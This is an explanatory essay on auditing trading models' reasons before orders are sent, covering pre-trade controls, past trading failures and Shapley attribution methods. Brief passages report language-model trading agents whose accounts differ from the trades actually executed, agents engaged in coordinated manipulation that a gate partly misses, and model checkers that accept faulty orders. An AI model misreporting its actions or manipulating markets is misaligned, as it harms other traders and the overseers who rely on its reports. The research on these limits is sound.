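# Interpretability for auditing a trading model before it acts

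## How a trading model's order reaches the market, and what is checked first

In algorithmic trading, a computer program decides at least one aspect of an order: whether to send it, when, at what price, in what quantity, or how to manage it afterwards. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates market supervision in the European Union, writes in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) that professional trading without such programs is now the exception. Older programs followed rules that a person wrote, but many programs now contain machine-learning models, which learn their behaviour from data and can produce orders that nobody at the firm can explain.

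Interpretability research tries to explain why a model produced a particular output. One proposed use is the pre-action audit, in which a firm would check the explanation for a trade before sending the order and could stop the order based on that check. Firms already run pre-trade controls at that point, which automatically limit an order's price, size, value or frequency, regardless of the reason for the order.

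### From data to the exchange

Following a single order shows where each check happens. The figures in this example are invented, but the sequence is ordinary. An investment fund's model uses inputs such as recent returns, trading volumes, company accounts and news items to forecast that one company's shares will beat the market by 40 basis points (0.4 percentage points) over the next five days. Another step, sometimes a separate program and sometimes part of the same model, weighs the forecast against risk, trading costs and current holdings, and sets a target position of 200,000 shares. The fund holds 50,000, so it needs to buy 150,000 more, worth €3 million at €20 a share. This whole trade is called the parent order.

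Large investors' orders are typically too big to execute at once without moving the price too far, as staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2014) explain in a review of research on fast trading. Sending the parent order in one piece would push the price up against the fund, so an algorithm splits it into child orders and sends them to the market over time. Here there might be 300 child orders spread across the day, each for 500 shares and €10,000. Each must pass the firm's pre-trade controls before it goes to an exchange or another trading venue. The venue then applies its own price limits and ceilings on value and volume, under the rule that the UK regulator, the FCA, reproduces as *Article 20 Pre-trade and post-trade controls*. ESMA tells firms not to rely on the venue's limits alone.

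Some firms already require a trader to authorise orders, individually or in batches, before they are sent. ESMA reads EU law as still treating this as algorithmic trading, because a program has set terms of the order. The definition excludes programs that only point out trading opportunities, provided that no algorithm handles the execution. It also excludes systems that only route orders to a venue, process them without setting any of their terms, confirm them, or handle post-trade paperwork. The trader who approves an order sees a reason for it only if someone has built a system to supply one.

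### Four kinds of system

What would count as a reason depends on which of these steps the model performs, and how long it has to perform them.

A fast market maker posts quotes, which are standing offers to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one, and earns the difference. Its model sets the prices and sizes of the quotes, and revises or cancels them within small fractions of a second as the market moves. There is usually no parent order, so the model's output is very nearly the order itself. A quote binds the firm that posts it, so ESMA expects quotes to pass pre-trade controls like any other order, and accepts that firms may write the controls into the quoting program.

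An execution algorithm starts from a parent order that a person or another system has already decided on. It does not evaluate whether the fund should own the shares. It chooses how to split the parent order into smaller child orders, when and where to send each one, and whether to pay the asking price now or wait for a better one. A child order may take only a moment, while the whole parent order may take hours. An engineer explaining why the algorithm sent an order for 500 shares at 11:42 would point to the unfilled part of the parent order and the state of the market at that minute.

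The portfolio forecasting model runs earlier in the process and less frequently, often once a day or less. It predicts returns for hundreds or thousands of securities, and these predictions determine the positions. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of newer systems, describes conventional models of this type as black boxes that give predictions without an explicit chain of reasoning. That description fits a large neural network well enough, but not a simple linear model, whose weights anyone can read.

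The survey by Xia and colleagues covers language-model agents, which are trading programs built around a large language model, the kind of text-trained system behind chatbots. An agent gathers prices, news and company filings, retrieves notes on its earlier trades, reasons in text, and issues an order subject to risk limits. It takes far longer to decide than a market maker does. It also produces a rationale, which is its written reason for the trade, including any reasoning text before the decision. Of the 185 studies in the survey, 80 describe systems that output trades and report a test of them, whether on past data, in simulation, on a benchmark or live. Only 47 of those 80 make clear how and when an order would have executed, which is a reason for caution about applying this literature's results to real order flow.

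ESMA reports that some market participants combine these systems, using neural networks, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or generative AI to form a trading signal that a conventional algorithm then turns into orders, often with no human involved. Explaining an order from such a chain requires tracing the parent order to the forecast and the child order to the execution logic. An audit that looked at only the forecast or only the execution logic could miss a fault in the other.

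### The limits an order must pass

In the EU, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, which practitioners call RTS 6, sets the controls. Its Article 15 lists price collars, which block or cancel orders outside a set price range; maximum order values and volumes, which block unusually large orders; and message limits, which cap how often a firm may submit, change or cancel orders. It also lists a throttle that must switch the system off after a set number of repeated executions of a strategy, until a designated member of staff switches it back on.

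Article 12 requires a "kill functionality", usually called a kill switch, that lets a firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every venue. It is an emergency measure for orders that have already passed the pre-trade controls and been sent.

The American counterpart is SEC Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, adopted in 2010. Its text in the Code of Federal Regulations, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), is more a general standard than a list of specific controls. Brokers and dealers with direct access to a market must have controls "reasonably designed" to reject orders that exceed credit or capital thresholds, fall outside appropriate price or size parameters, or look like duplicates. They must also block orders in securities that a customer may not trade. The 2011 text does not mention a message limit or a kill switch.

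| Control | RTS 6 (EU) | Rule 15c3-5 (US, 2011 text) | What the control compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price collar | Article 15(1)(a) | (c)(1)(ii) | The order's price with a permitted range |
| Maximum order value | Article 15(1)(b) | (c)(1)(ii), as a size parameter | Price times quantity with a ceiling |
| Maximum order volume | Article 15(1)(c) | (c)(1)(ii), as a size parameter | Quantity with a ceiling |
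| Message limit | Article 15(1)(d) | Not named | Number of messages with a ceiling |
| Repeated-execution throttle | Article 15(3) | Not named; duplicate check is nearest | Number of runs of a strategy with a ceiling |
| Credit, capital or risk limit | Article 15(4) and (5) | (c)(1)(i) | Total exposure with a threshold |
| Kill switch | Article 12 | Not named | Nothing; it cancels orders on command |

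Everything in the last column is a property of the order or of the running total of orders. The column does not include the forecast or the inputs behind it. Likewise, the FIX Trading Community's *ValueCheckTypeCodeSet*, part of a messaging standard for orders, has codes for price, notional value and quantity checks, and links the price and value codes to Article 15.

Suppose the fund's news feed delivered last year's profit announcement with today's date, and the model's forecast of 40 basis points is based on it. The parent order is still for 150,000 shares, and the child orders are still for €10,000 each, near the market price and sent at a normal rate. Every control in the table passes these orders, as it should by its own criteria.

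### Knight Capital, 2012

The controls still matter. The SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened without them at a broker that then handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares.

Knight's router was a program that took in parent orders and sent out child orders. It still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter had originally stopped Power Peg once the parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the code and did not retest Power Peg without it. In July 2012 Knight installed new code on the router's servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. The new code reused the flag that had formerly switched Power Peg on. Nobody reviewed the installation, and Knight had no written procedure that required a review.

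On the morning of 1 August, orders with the flag reached the eighth server and triggered the old function, which kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already filled. In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million executions in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of others it had not meant to sell. It lost over $460 million. The trading also affected other investors, because in 75 of the stocks Knight's executions made up more than a fifth of the volume and contributed to price moves of over five percent.

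The average execution was for roughly 100 shares, so a cap on the size of single orders would have caught few of them, if any. Knight's router had a price limit, but it did not cover orders that arrived before the market opened for the opening auction, as these 212 had. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop an order. Knight's main risk screen displayed positions after execution and relied on a person remembering the limits. The SEC said Knight lacked a simple safeguard that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. While trying to fix the fault, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg there as well. SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty in the agency's first enforcement action under the market access rule.

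Auditing the parent orders before acting on them would not have helped Knight, because all 212 came from real customers and an auditor who read the reason for each would have approved them all. The fault was later in the order path, where only a count of shares or money could have revealed it.

An earlier, smaller loss at Knight began instead with the inputs to its quotes. According to the SEC order, Knight ran a weekend recovery test with test data in October 2011, and one of its market-making desks kept using that data to generate quotes when trading opened on Monday. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It had no mechanism for testing whether its systems were relying on stale data. A check on the data's age would probably have been enough to prevent the loss. ESMA mentions warnings about old data feeds among the controls it expects, where relevant, even of firms that do not trade by algorithm.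 Such checks catch one known fault in the reasons behind an order, but a learned model's reasons can be wrong in many other ways.

### What ESMA found in 2024

In May 2022 a flash crash, a sudden plunge in share prices, hit the Nordic markets. ESMA and the national regulators sent questionnaires about pre-trade controls to a sample of investment firms. In January 2024 ESMA launched a fuller review of how firms set the limits, who governs them, and what happens when a firm outsources its trading (ESMA, 2024). It announced in July 2025, and the February 2026 briefing repeats, that most firms had built pre-trade controls into their trading and risk management, but that their practices in implementing and governing the controls were "often divergent and not always robust". The briefing gives no figures for either finding, so it can't be used to estimate how many firms fell short.

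In its guidance, ESMA distinguishes hard blocks from soft blocks. A hard block stops the order, and no trader may override it, even with a colleague's consent, unless the limit has first been thoroughly reviewed with risk management and compliance involved. A soft block gives a warning at a lower threshold, which the trader may dismiss, preferably by a deliberate act such as entering the order again. RTS 6 requires hard blocks, while ESMA strongly recommends soft blocks.

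ESMA also states that limits on child orders alone are not enough. Firms should apply value or volume limits to both the parent order and each child order, and should check the running total of the child orders against the parent, to guard against loops in the executing algorithm. A loop of that sort caused Knight's losses in 2012. ESMA (2026) stated on publishing the briefing that it is not binding.

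The guidance does address the model's signals in one place. When firms set their limits, they should consider the full range of trading signals that their systems might act on, including signals from more advanced AI. Staff therefore take the signals into account when they choose a limit, but the check on each later order still just compares two numbers.

### What interpretability means

Interpretability research aims to let people understand why a model gave a particular output. One of its three broad approaches is to use a model that is readable by design. A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds the results to produce its forecast, so an analyst can see directly that 25 of the forecast's 40 basis points came from recent returns and 15 from a news item. A small decision tree is also readable because it reaches its answer through a short series of yes-or-no conditions.

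When the model is too large or complex for that, an analyst can leave it unchanged and compute an explanation afterwards. This is usually an attribution, which divides the model's output among its inputs according to how much each contributed. It can look exactly like the breakdown of the linear forecast, but it is an estimate made by a separate method from outside the model, and different methods may divide the same forecast differently.

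The remaining route is to examine the model's internals. A neural network computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, between its inputs and its output. Researchers try to work out which patterns in the activations correspond to something recognisable, such as credit risk, and whether changing a pattern changes the output. This requires access to the network itself, which a firm that rents a model from an outside supplier may not have. The rationale that a language-model agent gives for a trade is another output of the model rather than one of these routes, and an auditor would have to test whether it matches what produced the trade.

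## What it means to explain a trade before making it

A firm's check on a trade counts as a pre-action audit if the check, and the account of the model's reasons that it relies on, meet four conditions.

1. Timing: the account exists before the firm sends the order.
2. Faithfulness: the account reports what in fact produced the order, which may differ from a reason that would have justified it.
3. Specificity: the account contains enough about this particular order for a checker to judge the reason acceptable or unacceptable.
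4. Power to stop: a person or program other than the trading model can stop the order because of what the account contains.

Suppose a model proposes to sell 50,000 shares of one company at $40. The order is worth $2 million, and the model predicts a gain of 6 basis points, or $1,200, which is 2.4 cents a share. This is a parent order, so the audit would take place before an execution algorithm splits it into smaller orders.

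The explanation "The model predicts that the price will fall" may be true, but it gives a checker nothing to verify. A more useful explanation would break the prediction down. For a predicted fall of 6 basis points, it might attribute 4 to heavy selling in the past hour and 2 to a news report about a supplier. The checker could then find out whether the selling happened, when the report appeared, and whether the firm allows this model to trade on news. If the firm doesn't allow it, the checker could stop the order.

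*Explainable AI in Finance* (Wilson, 2025), a report for the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, uses "post-hoc", or "after-the-fact", for explanations that a separate method computes. The term can mislead here because the "fact" is the prediction, not the trade. If a model makes a forecast at 10:00:00, a second program explains it at 10:00:02, and the firm sends the order at 10:00:05, the explanation is post-hoc but still early enough for an audit. The report also distinguishes global explanations, which cover how a model works overall, from local ones, which cover a single output and are the kind an audit needs.

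### Practices that resemble an audit

A decision log records the inputs, the forecast and perhaps a rationale when the model makes its decision. It can meet the first three conditions, but it can't stop a trade unless a person or program reads it before the order is sent. Knight Capital had a warning of this kind on the morning of its 2012 losses, when an internal system sent staff 97 automated emails before the market opened. The SEC found that the emails referred to the router and identified an error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and did not act on them that day.

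Post-trade explanations also come too late to stop the order. *AStockArena* (2026), a test of language-model trading agents, is a careful example of the practice. It first compares each agent's holdings before and after each trading window to establish what the agent bought and sold, because an agent's report can differ from what the market executed. It then checks the agent's stated reasons against the evidence. For two successive trades in the same stock, it also tests whether new information, a change in the market or the agent's earlier reasoning explains the later one. Xia and colleagues recommend that a narrative written after a trade cite the order's identifier and a cryptographic fingerprint of the data behind it, so that an auditor can replay the decision. Without that link, they consider such narratives qualitative summaries and not audit evidence.

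Validating a model before deployment doesn't explain individual trades. A validator who approves a model in January learns how it tends to behave, but not why it will propose selling 50,000 shares in June. The validator can keep the model out of use, but can't block one particular order.

A pre-trade control can stop an order before it is placed, but it doesn't consider the reason for the order. *Vibe-Trading* (2026) describes software for trading agents that deliberately keeps the control separate from the reasoning. A gate checks every order against a mandate from the user, which covers instruments, order size, exposure, leverage and daily activity, and has an expiry date. Research results cannot widen the mandate, however well supported they are, and the gate lets a permitted order through even when the reason for it is bad.

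*AllPath* (2026) describes a language-model trading agent in actual use that comes closer. Ordinary code tests the agent's trading rules against live prices every 15 to 60 minutes. Some rules put an order in a queue, along with the trigger price, the text of the rule and the intent, and a person approves or rejects it. Other rules trade directly, subject only to risk limits. For a queued order, the text of the rule is faithful in a narrow sense, because the code did propose the order when the rule's condition came true. The text does not explain why the strategy contains that rule, and the agent can propose revisions to the strategy. The agent can also propose orders in conversation. These join the same queue, but any reason the agent gives for them would need separate testing for faithfulness.

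### Four hard cases

In the first case, the model proposes selling the 50,000 shares because a confidential memo, which reached its document store by mistake, shows that the company will miss its profit forecast. The trade would probably earn far more than 6 basis points, and a checker who cared only about profit would approve it. "Acceptable" therefore has to cover the law and the firm's policies as well as the expected return.

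The account's value as legal evidence depends on how a court reads insider trading law. A legal briefing on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' articles, lists the elements of insider trading in the US: a purchase or sale of securities, on the basis of material nonpublic information, in breach of a duty of trust or confidence, with intent to deceive. Courts disagree about "on the basis of". Some require proof that the trader used the information, while others require only that the trader knowingly possessed it, which is the standard the SEC prefers. A faithful account showing that the memo contributed nothing to the sale would be useful evidence for the firm under the first reading, but it might be no defence under the second, and the firm would then have done better to keep the memo away from the model.

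According to the briefing, no reported case has yet dealt with insider trading by or through an AI model, and the SEC will probably concentrate on the people and procedures around the model, including whether a person reviewed its outputs. An audit could then count against the firm, because a reviewer who read about the memo and still approved the sale would have known what the model was trading on.

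A sound rule can also produce a bad trade if its input is wrong. Suppose a program sells when the share trades above the value implied by an index future, a contract whose price follows the wider market. The last price it received for the future implies a value of $39.976, so selling at $40 should gain 2.4 cents a share. But the feed froze three minutes ago, and the future's current price implies $40.03. The sale would give up 3 cents a share, or $1,500 in total. The explanation "Sell, because the share is 2.4 cents above its implied value" is faithful because it gives the program's actual reason for the order, but that reason relies on an outdated price. To catch the error, the checker needs the explanation to include the price's age and source.

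A simple check on the data's age, which Knight lacked in 2011, would also catch a trade based on stale data. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026), a paper on agents that trade in prediction markets, describes a system with a module that rejects orders that rely on stale data or break its risk limits.

In the third case, the program posts a series of large buy orders for the same share before selling, to make demand look strong, and cancels each one before it executes. The 50,000 shares then sell at a higher price. This is spoofing, a form of market manipulation, although each order could be normal in size and price.

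In *ReguSim*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether four language models could recognise such patterns in synthetic trading records. In one example, a trader cancelled seven large orders within nine records, and the only two orders that went through were for 49 and 52 shares. All four models identified this as spoofing. Across all the spoofing tests, the models' F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms into a figure out of 100, ranged from 74.9 to 83.5. The models could see which orders the trader had cancelled, but a checker deciding before the first order goes out would have to find the plan to cancel in the program's reasons.

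A model's explanation of a trade has to cover the whole plan, because a check on one order at a time would miss a pattern that spans several orders, even if every explanation it received were true. *Your Agent Says Yes* (2026), a paper on manipulation by trading agents, describes a partial solution, a gate that allows, flags or blocks each proposed action before it reaches the exchange. The gate is meant to detect coordinated trading, among other patterns, but it receives only the action, a limited memory and up to five of the agent's earlier messages. It does not receive the messages among all the agents or the agent's current record of reasoning and actions. Blocking one action also does not undo the agent's earlier steps or prevent another agent from completing the scheme.

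In the last case, the explanation is true and complete but unusable. A linear model adds up 300 weighted inputs to reach its forecast of 6 basis points. The average contribution is 0.02 basis points and the largest is 0.15. A reviewer could check the arithmetic but could hardly judge whether the reason for the trade was good. Grouping the inputs would help, for example into 3.5 basis points from recent prices and 2.5 from company accounts. But it would also hide contributions that offset each other, since the 3.5 might be 9 points in favour of selling minus 5.5 against.

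Wilson asks of any explanation, "explainable to whom?" A program could compare the 300 contributions with those behind thousands of earlier orders and report that today's pattern is unusual. That gives a checker something to act on, although an unusual reason may be a good one. Specificity therefore depends on who or what checks the explanation and on the standard applied, and the firm has to settle both in advance. If no available checker can judge the 300 numbers, the order fails the definition even though the account contains nothing false. The firm must then either block the order, and perhaps nearly everything else the model proposes, or send it relying on pre-trade controls alone.

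### The argument in five premises

The case for pre-action audits depends on five claims:

1. Executed trades are costly or impossible to undo.
2. Limits on orders take no account of reasons, so they miss bad ones.
3. An explanation can reveal a bad reason.
4. It can do so in time, before the delay destroys the value of the trade.
5. The checker can act on the explanation well, stopping bad trades without stopping too many good ones.

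Firms need an explanation before a trade only if the trade would be expensive to undo. Otherwise, they could read the explanation afterwards. If limits caught bad reasons, firms wouldn't need explanations at all. The explanation must also reveal the real reason, arrive in time and be clear to the checker, or it would add cost and possibly new errors.

The last three claims are about how well particular methods work, so they need experimental evidence. Wilson lists explaining fast transactions instantly and understandably among the unsolved technical problems. The checker may also be unreliable. Luo and colleagues gave language models 128 orders that a simulated trading engine had rejected, and asked whether each was acceptable. Claude Fable wrongly accepted 8 when it saw the rules, the trader's holdings and the order, and 19 when it also saw the trader's rationale. An explicit instruction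 to check the order reduced the number to 2. The effects for the other three models were too uncertain to confirm, so the result shouldn't be generalized beyond Claude Fable. The first two claims are easier to assess without experiments, because market rules and past cases bear on them directly.

### Can a firm undo a trade?

A firm that regrets a trade could ask to have it cancelled. In the US, FINRA, the self-regulatory body for brokers, has rules for this. Under its *11891. General*, a trade is "clearly erroneous" when there is an obvious error in one of its terms, such as the price, the number of shares or the identity of the security. A sale made for a bad reason does not meet this definition if its terms are correct.

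FINRA's *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities* governs off-exchange trades in listed shares. Most large US shares have price bands that move with the market during the day. For those shares, a FINRA officer can review a trade made in normal hours only in a few situations, such as when the bands were unavailable, a technical fault produced a trade outside them, or the trade took place during a halt. The sale at $40, with the market at $40, fits none of these. Outside normal hours, an officer can usually cancel a trade in a $40 share only if its price is at least 10 percent, or $4, away from the reference price.

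One clause does concern the information behind the trades. An officer must void a series of trades if they all relied on the same fundamentally wrong or grossly misread information about a security's issuance and a severe valuation error resulted. The clause does not cover trades that have already settled, and a fault inside one firm's model would be unlikely to qualify.

The other party to a mistaken trade has often gained from it, so they may not agree to cancel. An SEC order on the history of these rules describes a trade ten points away from the best quoted price. One party called it an obvious error, and the other refused to cancel it. Until April 1990, FINRA's predecessor had no authority to cancel such a trade.

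The remaining option is to trade in the opposite direction. If buyers are bidding $40.00 and sellers are asking $40.02, buying back the 50,000 shares immediately costs at least $1,000, and more if the purchase pushes the price up. That is nearly as much as the original trade was supposed to earn, but only 5 basis points of $2 million. A firm could afford this now and then, and might prefer it to auditing every order. The cost grows with the size of the position and the time it takes someone to notice the mistake. Communication failures can also add to it. *Vibe-Trading* warns that a broker's reply may get lost after it accepts an order. A program that assumes the order failed because no reply came could then sell another 50,000 shares.

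Paying money afterwards cannot undo insider trading. Insider trading requires a purchase or sale, and buying the shares back does not erase the original sale. A checker that stops the order prevents the sale from happening. According to the briefing on Mondaq, deciding to keep shares, even because of inside information, is generally not insider trading, although a firm can still break the rules on safeguarding such information without trading.

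The first premise is true, but its importance varies greatly. Legal violations and harm that has already reached other traders are impossible to undo, but a single honest mistake of ordinary size may cost about $1,000.

### Would better limits be enough?

A sceptic can accept all this and still see no need for explanations, because risk controls work whatever the model's reasons were. Position limits cap what a firm can hold, stop-losses close positions that fall too far, and the firm can quickly unwind other bad trades. *Beyond Forecasting* describes a system with a module that limits the size of each trade, the total exposure and the exposure to any one event. The module also closes positions whose losses pass a fixed fraction of their cost, and it stops opening new ones when the portfolio has fallen too far from its peak. These checks run in code outside the language model's prompt, so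 nothing the model writes can override them.

The best-known accidents support the sceptic's case. On 2 May 2022, according to the FCA, a trader at Citigroup's London business meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but mistakenly entered one worth $444 billion. Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The other $189 billion went to an algorithm that was to sell it in portions over the day, and $1.4 billion of shares were sold before the trader's cancellation took effect. The FCA fined the firm £27,766,200, and the PRA, the UK's banking supervisor, fined it another £33,880,000 (*Final Notice*, 2024). In its notice, as quoted in The Independent's *Regulators fine Citigroup after £1.1bn of equities sold in ‘fat-finger’ error*, the FCA criticised the absence of a hard block that would have rejected the entire basket, and found that the trader could override a pop-up alert.

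Explaining the trader's reasons would not have helped, since there may have been nothing wrong with wanting to sell $58 million of shares. Explaining Knight's customer orders would not have helped either, for the same reason. Neither case supports pre-action audits, and a firm with weak limits should fix those first.

A trading limit must leave room for normal business. A firm that regularly trades $2 million of shares can't set a limit that stops the 50,000-share sale, so the order passes whether the model's reason is heavy selling, a frozen price or a stolen memo. Stop-losses won't catch the trade based on the memo either, because it makes money.

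Another weakness of quick unwinding is that someone first has to notice a problem, and trading results reveal problems slowly. Suppose the outcomes of individual trades have a standard deviation of 100 basis points. To distinguish an average gain of 6 basis points from no gain, with the usual margin of two standard errors, a firm needs 2 × 100/√n to be no larger than 6, where n is the number of independent trades, so it needs about 1,100 trades. A model whose reasons had stopped making sense could lose its entire advantage and trade for months before the loss was clear from its results.

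The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) alleges that Jian Wu, who built forecasting models at the investment firm Two Sigma, secretly altered at least fourteen models between November 2021 and August 2023. The changes allegedly made the models effectively copy the forecasts of other models at the firm, while Wu presented their forecasts as original. Two Sigma then allegedly traded in amounts, concentrations and frequencies it had not intended, which cost some clients at least $165 million. The firm later repaid them. These are allegations, not findings, but they describe a kind of fault that could persist for 21 months while the orders looked normal. It is unclear whether explanations would have exposed it, because a checker reading one forecast at a time might have found each one reasonable. The checker would have had to compare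 the models with one another to see the copying.

The second premise therefore holds for orders of ordinary size and price, which are most of what a firm sends. However, a firm can often catch a known kind of bad reason, such as a frozen price, with a simple check and no explanation. The audit's distinctive use is to catch faults that nobody anticipated, which the checker will have to judge without a ready-made rule.

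## Showing which inputs produced a forecast

Before a checker can judge the reason for a forecast, someone has to find out which inputs produced the forecast. For some models this takes only arithmetic.

### Models that need no explainer

A linear factor model computes its forecast as a weighted sum of a few measured characteristics of a share, called factors. Suppose one such model adds 2 basis points for each unit of momentum (how strongly the share has risen lately) and 1.5 for each unit of cheapness relative to the company's accounts, and subtracts 1 for each unit of volatility. A share scores 2 on momentum, 1 on cheapness and −0.5 on volatility. The forecast is 4 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 6 basis points, and those three terms account for all of it. If a checker discovers that the momentum score should have been 0.5, she can replace the 4 with a 1 and see that the forecast falls to 3.

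In a small decision tree, the path to a forecast shows which conditions produced it. The tree might forecast a rise of 5 basis points when buy orders exceed sell orders by at least 30 percent and the gap between the best buying and selling prices is under two cents. The path also shows how narrowly the share met each condition. If the excess was 31 percent, the checker knows that a slightly smaller one would have changed the forecast.

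An additive model adds up the contributions of its inputs, as a linear model does, but replaces each fixed weight with a curve. Momentum might add 3 basis points at a score of 2 and only slightly more at a score of 4. The checker reads one number off each curve and adds them up.

These models stay readable only while they stay small, unlike the linear model with 300 inputs in the previous section.

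The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin makes the best-known case for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She argues that people should use them for high-stakes decisions instead of computing explanations for black boxes. One of her reasons is that a simple explanation can't be completely faithful to a complex model, because if it were, it could replace the model. An explanation that matches the model 90 percent of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the user can't tell which ones.

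An explanation that reproduces a model's outputs may still be wrong about which inputs the model used. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS's scores, found that the simple model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But COMPAS could have produced those scores from age and criminal history alone, since both correlate with race.

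Rudin also argues that readable models lose little accuracy, and she calls the supposed trade-off a myth for structured data with meaningful inputs. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1 percent. Being able to read the models helped more, because it exposed faults in the data that the team could correct. She reports that a three-rule model using only age and past crimes predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

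The usual objection to simple models is that they forecast less accurately. Wilson recommends readable models for regulation and risk management, where interpretability ranks above predictive accuracy, which implies that they are at a disadvantage where accuracy matters more. Even a small loss of accuracy could matter in trading, because a difference of 1 percent that a grid operator can ignore might be a large part of a trading model's advantage over chance.

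*Explainable Deep Learning for Price—Trade Dynamics* (Naviglio and Lillo, 2026) compares a linear model with a neural network on ten Nasdaq shares, using data from June 2024. Both models predicted the next price change from the previous 20 price changes and the previous 20 trade volumes, with volumes counted as positive when a buyer initiated the trade and negative when a seller did. Naviglio and Lillo trained both models on the first half of the data and tested them on the second. The network forecast better for nine of the ten shares. Averaged over all ten, the linear model explained 5.0 percent of the variation in price changes and the network 7.1 percent, so a firm that chose the linear model would have given up a noticeable amount of accuracy. Naviglio and Lillo then used attributions to work out what the network had learned, in order to find a better model that was still readable.

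### Sharing a forecast between two inputs

The most common attributions in finance are Shapley values. The economist Lloyd Shapley devised the formula in the 1950s to divide a group's winnings among its members. Here the group is the model's inputs and the winnings are the forecast. For input j, out of n inputs in total, the formula is:

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

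The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out j, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The term v(S) is the model's forecast when it has only the inputs in S, so the second bracket is the change in the forecast when j is added. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before j.

A hypothetical model has two inputs, momentum and order imbalance (the excess of buying over selling). It forecasts 0 basis points with neither input, 2 with momentum alone, 1 with order imbalance alone, and 6 with both.

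| Order in which the inputs enter | M adds | O adds |
|---|---|---|
| M, then O | 2 | 4 |
| O, then M | 5 | 1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 3.5 | 2.5 |

The two values add up to 6. Shapley values always add up to the forecast minus the starting point, and the starting point here is 0.

Half of this forecast, 3 basis points, appears only when both inputs are present, and the formula splits that part equally between them. Removing momentum would therefore lower the forecast by 5, not by the 3.5 attributed to it. Suppose the momentum figure is stale and the trade costs 2 basis points. Subtracting 3.5 from 6 leaves 2.5, so the trade still looks worthwhile. But the model's actual forecast without momentum is 1, so the trade would lose money. The attribution identified the right input, but the checker needs to rerun the model without it before deciding.

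### Many inputs, and what "without" means

Two inputs can form only four sets, so the method needs four forecasts. Naviglio and Lillo's network has 40 inputs, which can form about 1.1 trillion sets, so software has to use shortcuts instead of computing a forecast for every set.

TreeSHAP is a faster way to compute Shapley values for models built from decision trees. Any one path through a tree tests only some of the inputs, so TreeSHAP does not have to try every set of inputs separately. For each tree, it tracks the proportion of possible sets that would lead to each end point, then adds up the results across trees. The values are exact, given a particular way of treating missing inputs.

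KernelSHAP works on any model, because it needs only the model's outputs. It samples possible sets of inputs, replaces the inputs outside each set with stand-in values, and records the forecasts. It then fits a weighted linear regression whose coefficients are the estimated Shapley values. A different sample can give somewhat different estimates. Naviglio and Lillo used a third method, DeepExplainer, for their neural network. It approximates the values by working backwards through the network's layers. Some trades must be made too quickly for any of these calculations.

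Every method also has to define what a forecast "without momentum" is, since a trading model needs a number for every input. The substitute number is called the baseline. Suppose a linear model adds 0.5 basis points for every million shares traded, and 12 million shares have traded today against an average of 10 million. Trading volume receives credit for 6 basis points if the baseline is zero, which compares today with a day of no trading, and for 1 basis point if the baseline is the average, which compares today with a normal day. Both answers are correct. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) warns against baselines of zero because the meaning of zero can be arbitrary.

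A single average day is not always a good baseline. If inputs affect one another, the model's forecast for an average day can differ from its average forecast. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) recommends computing the attribution against many baselines drawn from real data and averaging the results. For linear models, one average baseline gives the same answer. The firm must still choose which data to draw from. If it uses a calm month, the attribution could give volatility much of the credit for trades in a turbulent month.

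### When two inputs carry the same information

Market inputs often move together, which can cause credit for a forecast to go to the wrong input. In the extreme case, one input duplicates another. Suppose a firm buys the same momentum figure from two vendors and gives both copies, M1 and M2, to its model. The figure averages 0 over time and is 1 today. The table shows three different models that all forecast 4 basis points today and make the same forecast as each other whenever the two vendors' figures match.

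There are two common ways to fill in a missing input. The interventional version draws a value from the data without regard to the other inputs. The conditional version draws a value consistent with the known inputs, so if M1 is known, M2 is too.

| Model's forecast | Interventional credit (M1, M2) | Conditional credit (M1, M2) | Forecast if M1 freezes at 1 and M2 falls to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × M1 | 4, 0 | 2, 2 | 4 |
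| 2 × M1 + 2 × M2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2 |
| 10 × M1 − 6 × M2 | 10, −6 | 2, 2 | 10 |

In the last column, true momentum has dropped to 0, so the right forecast would be 0. The interventional values show how wrong each model's forecast would be if the first vendor's feed froze. The conditional values are the same for all three models and do not show this error.

The conditional version also gives M2 half the credit in the first model, which never uses M2. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* reports the same effect in a linear model with an unused input. If the firm had forbidden M2, a checker would stop the trade because of an input that had no effect on it. Rudin describes this kind of mistake in the COMPAS case.

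The interventional version also has a problem, because it feeds the model combinations of inputs that never occur. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) gives the example of a person under 16 with a driving licence. In the duplicate example, the impossible combination is a momentum of 1 from one vendor and 0 from the other. A linear model still responds predictably to such inputs, but a complex model that wasn't trained on them could produce almost anything.

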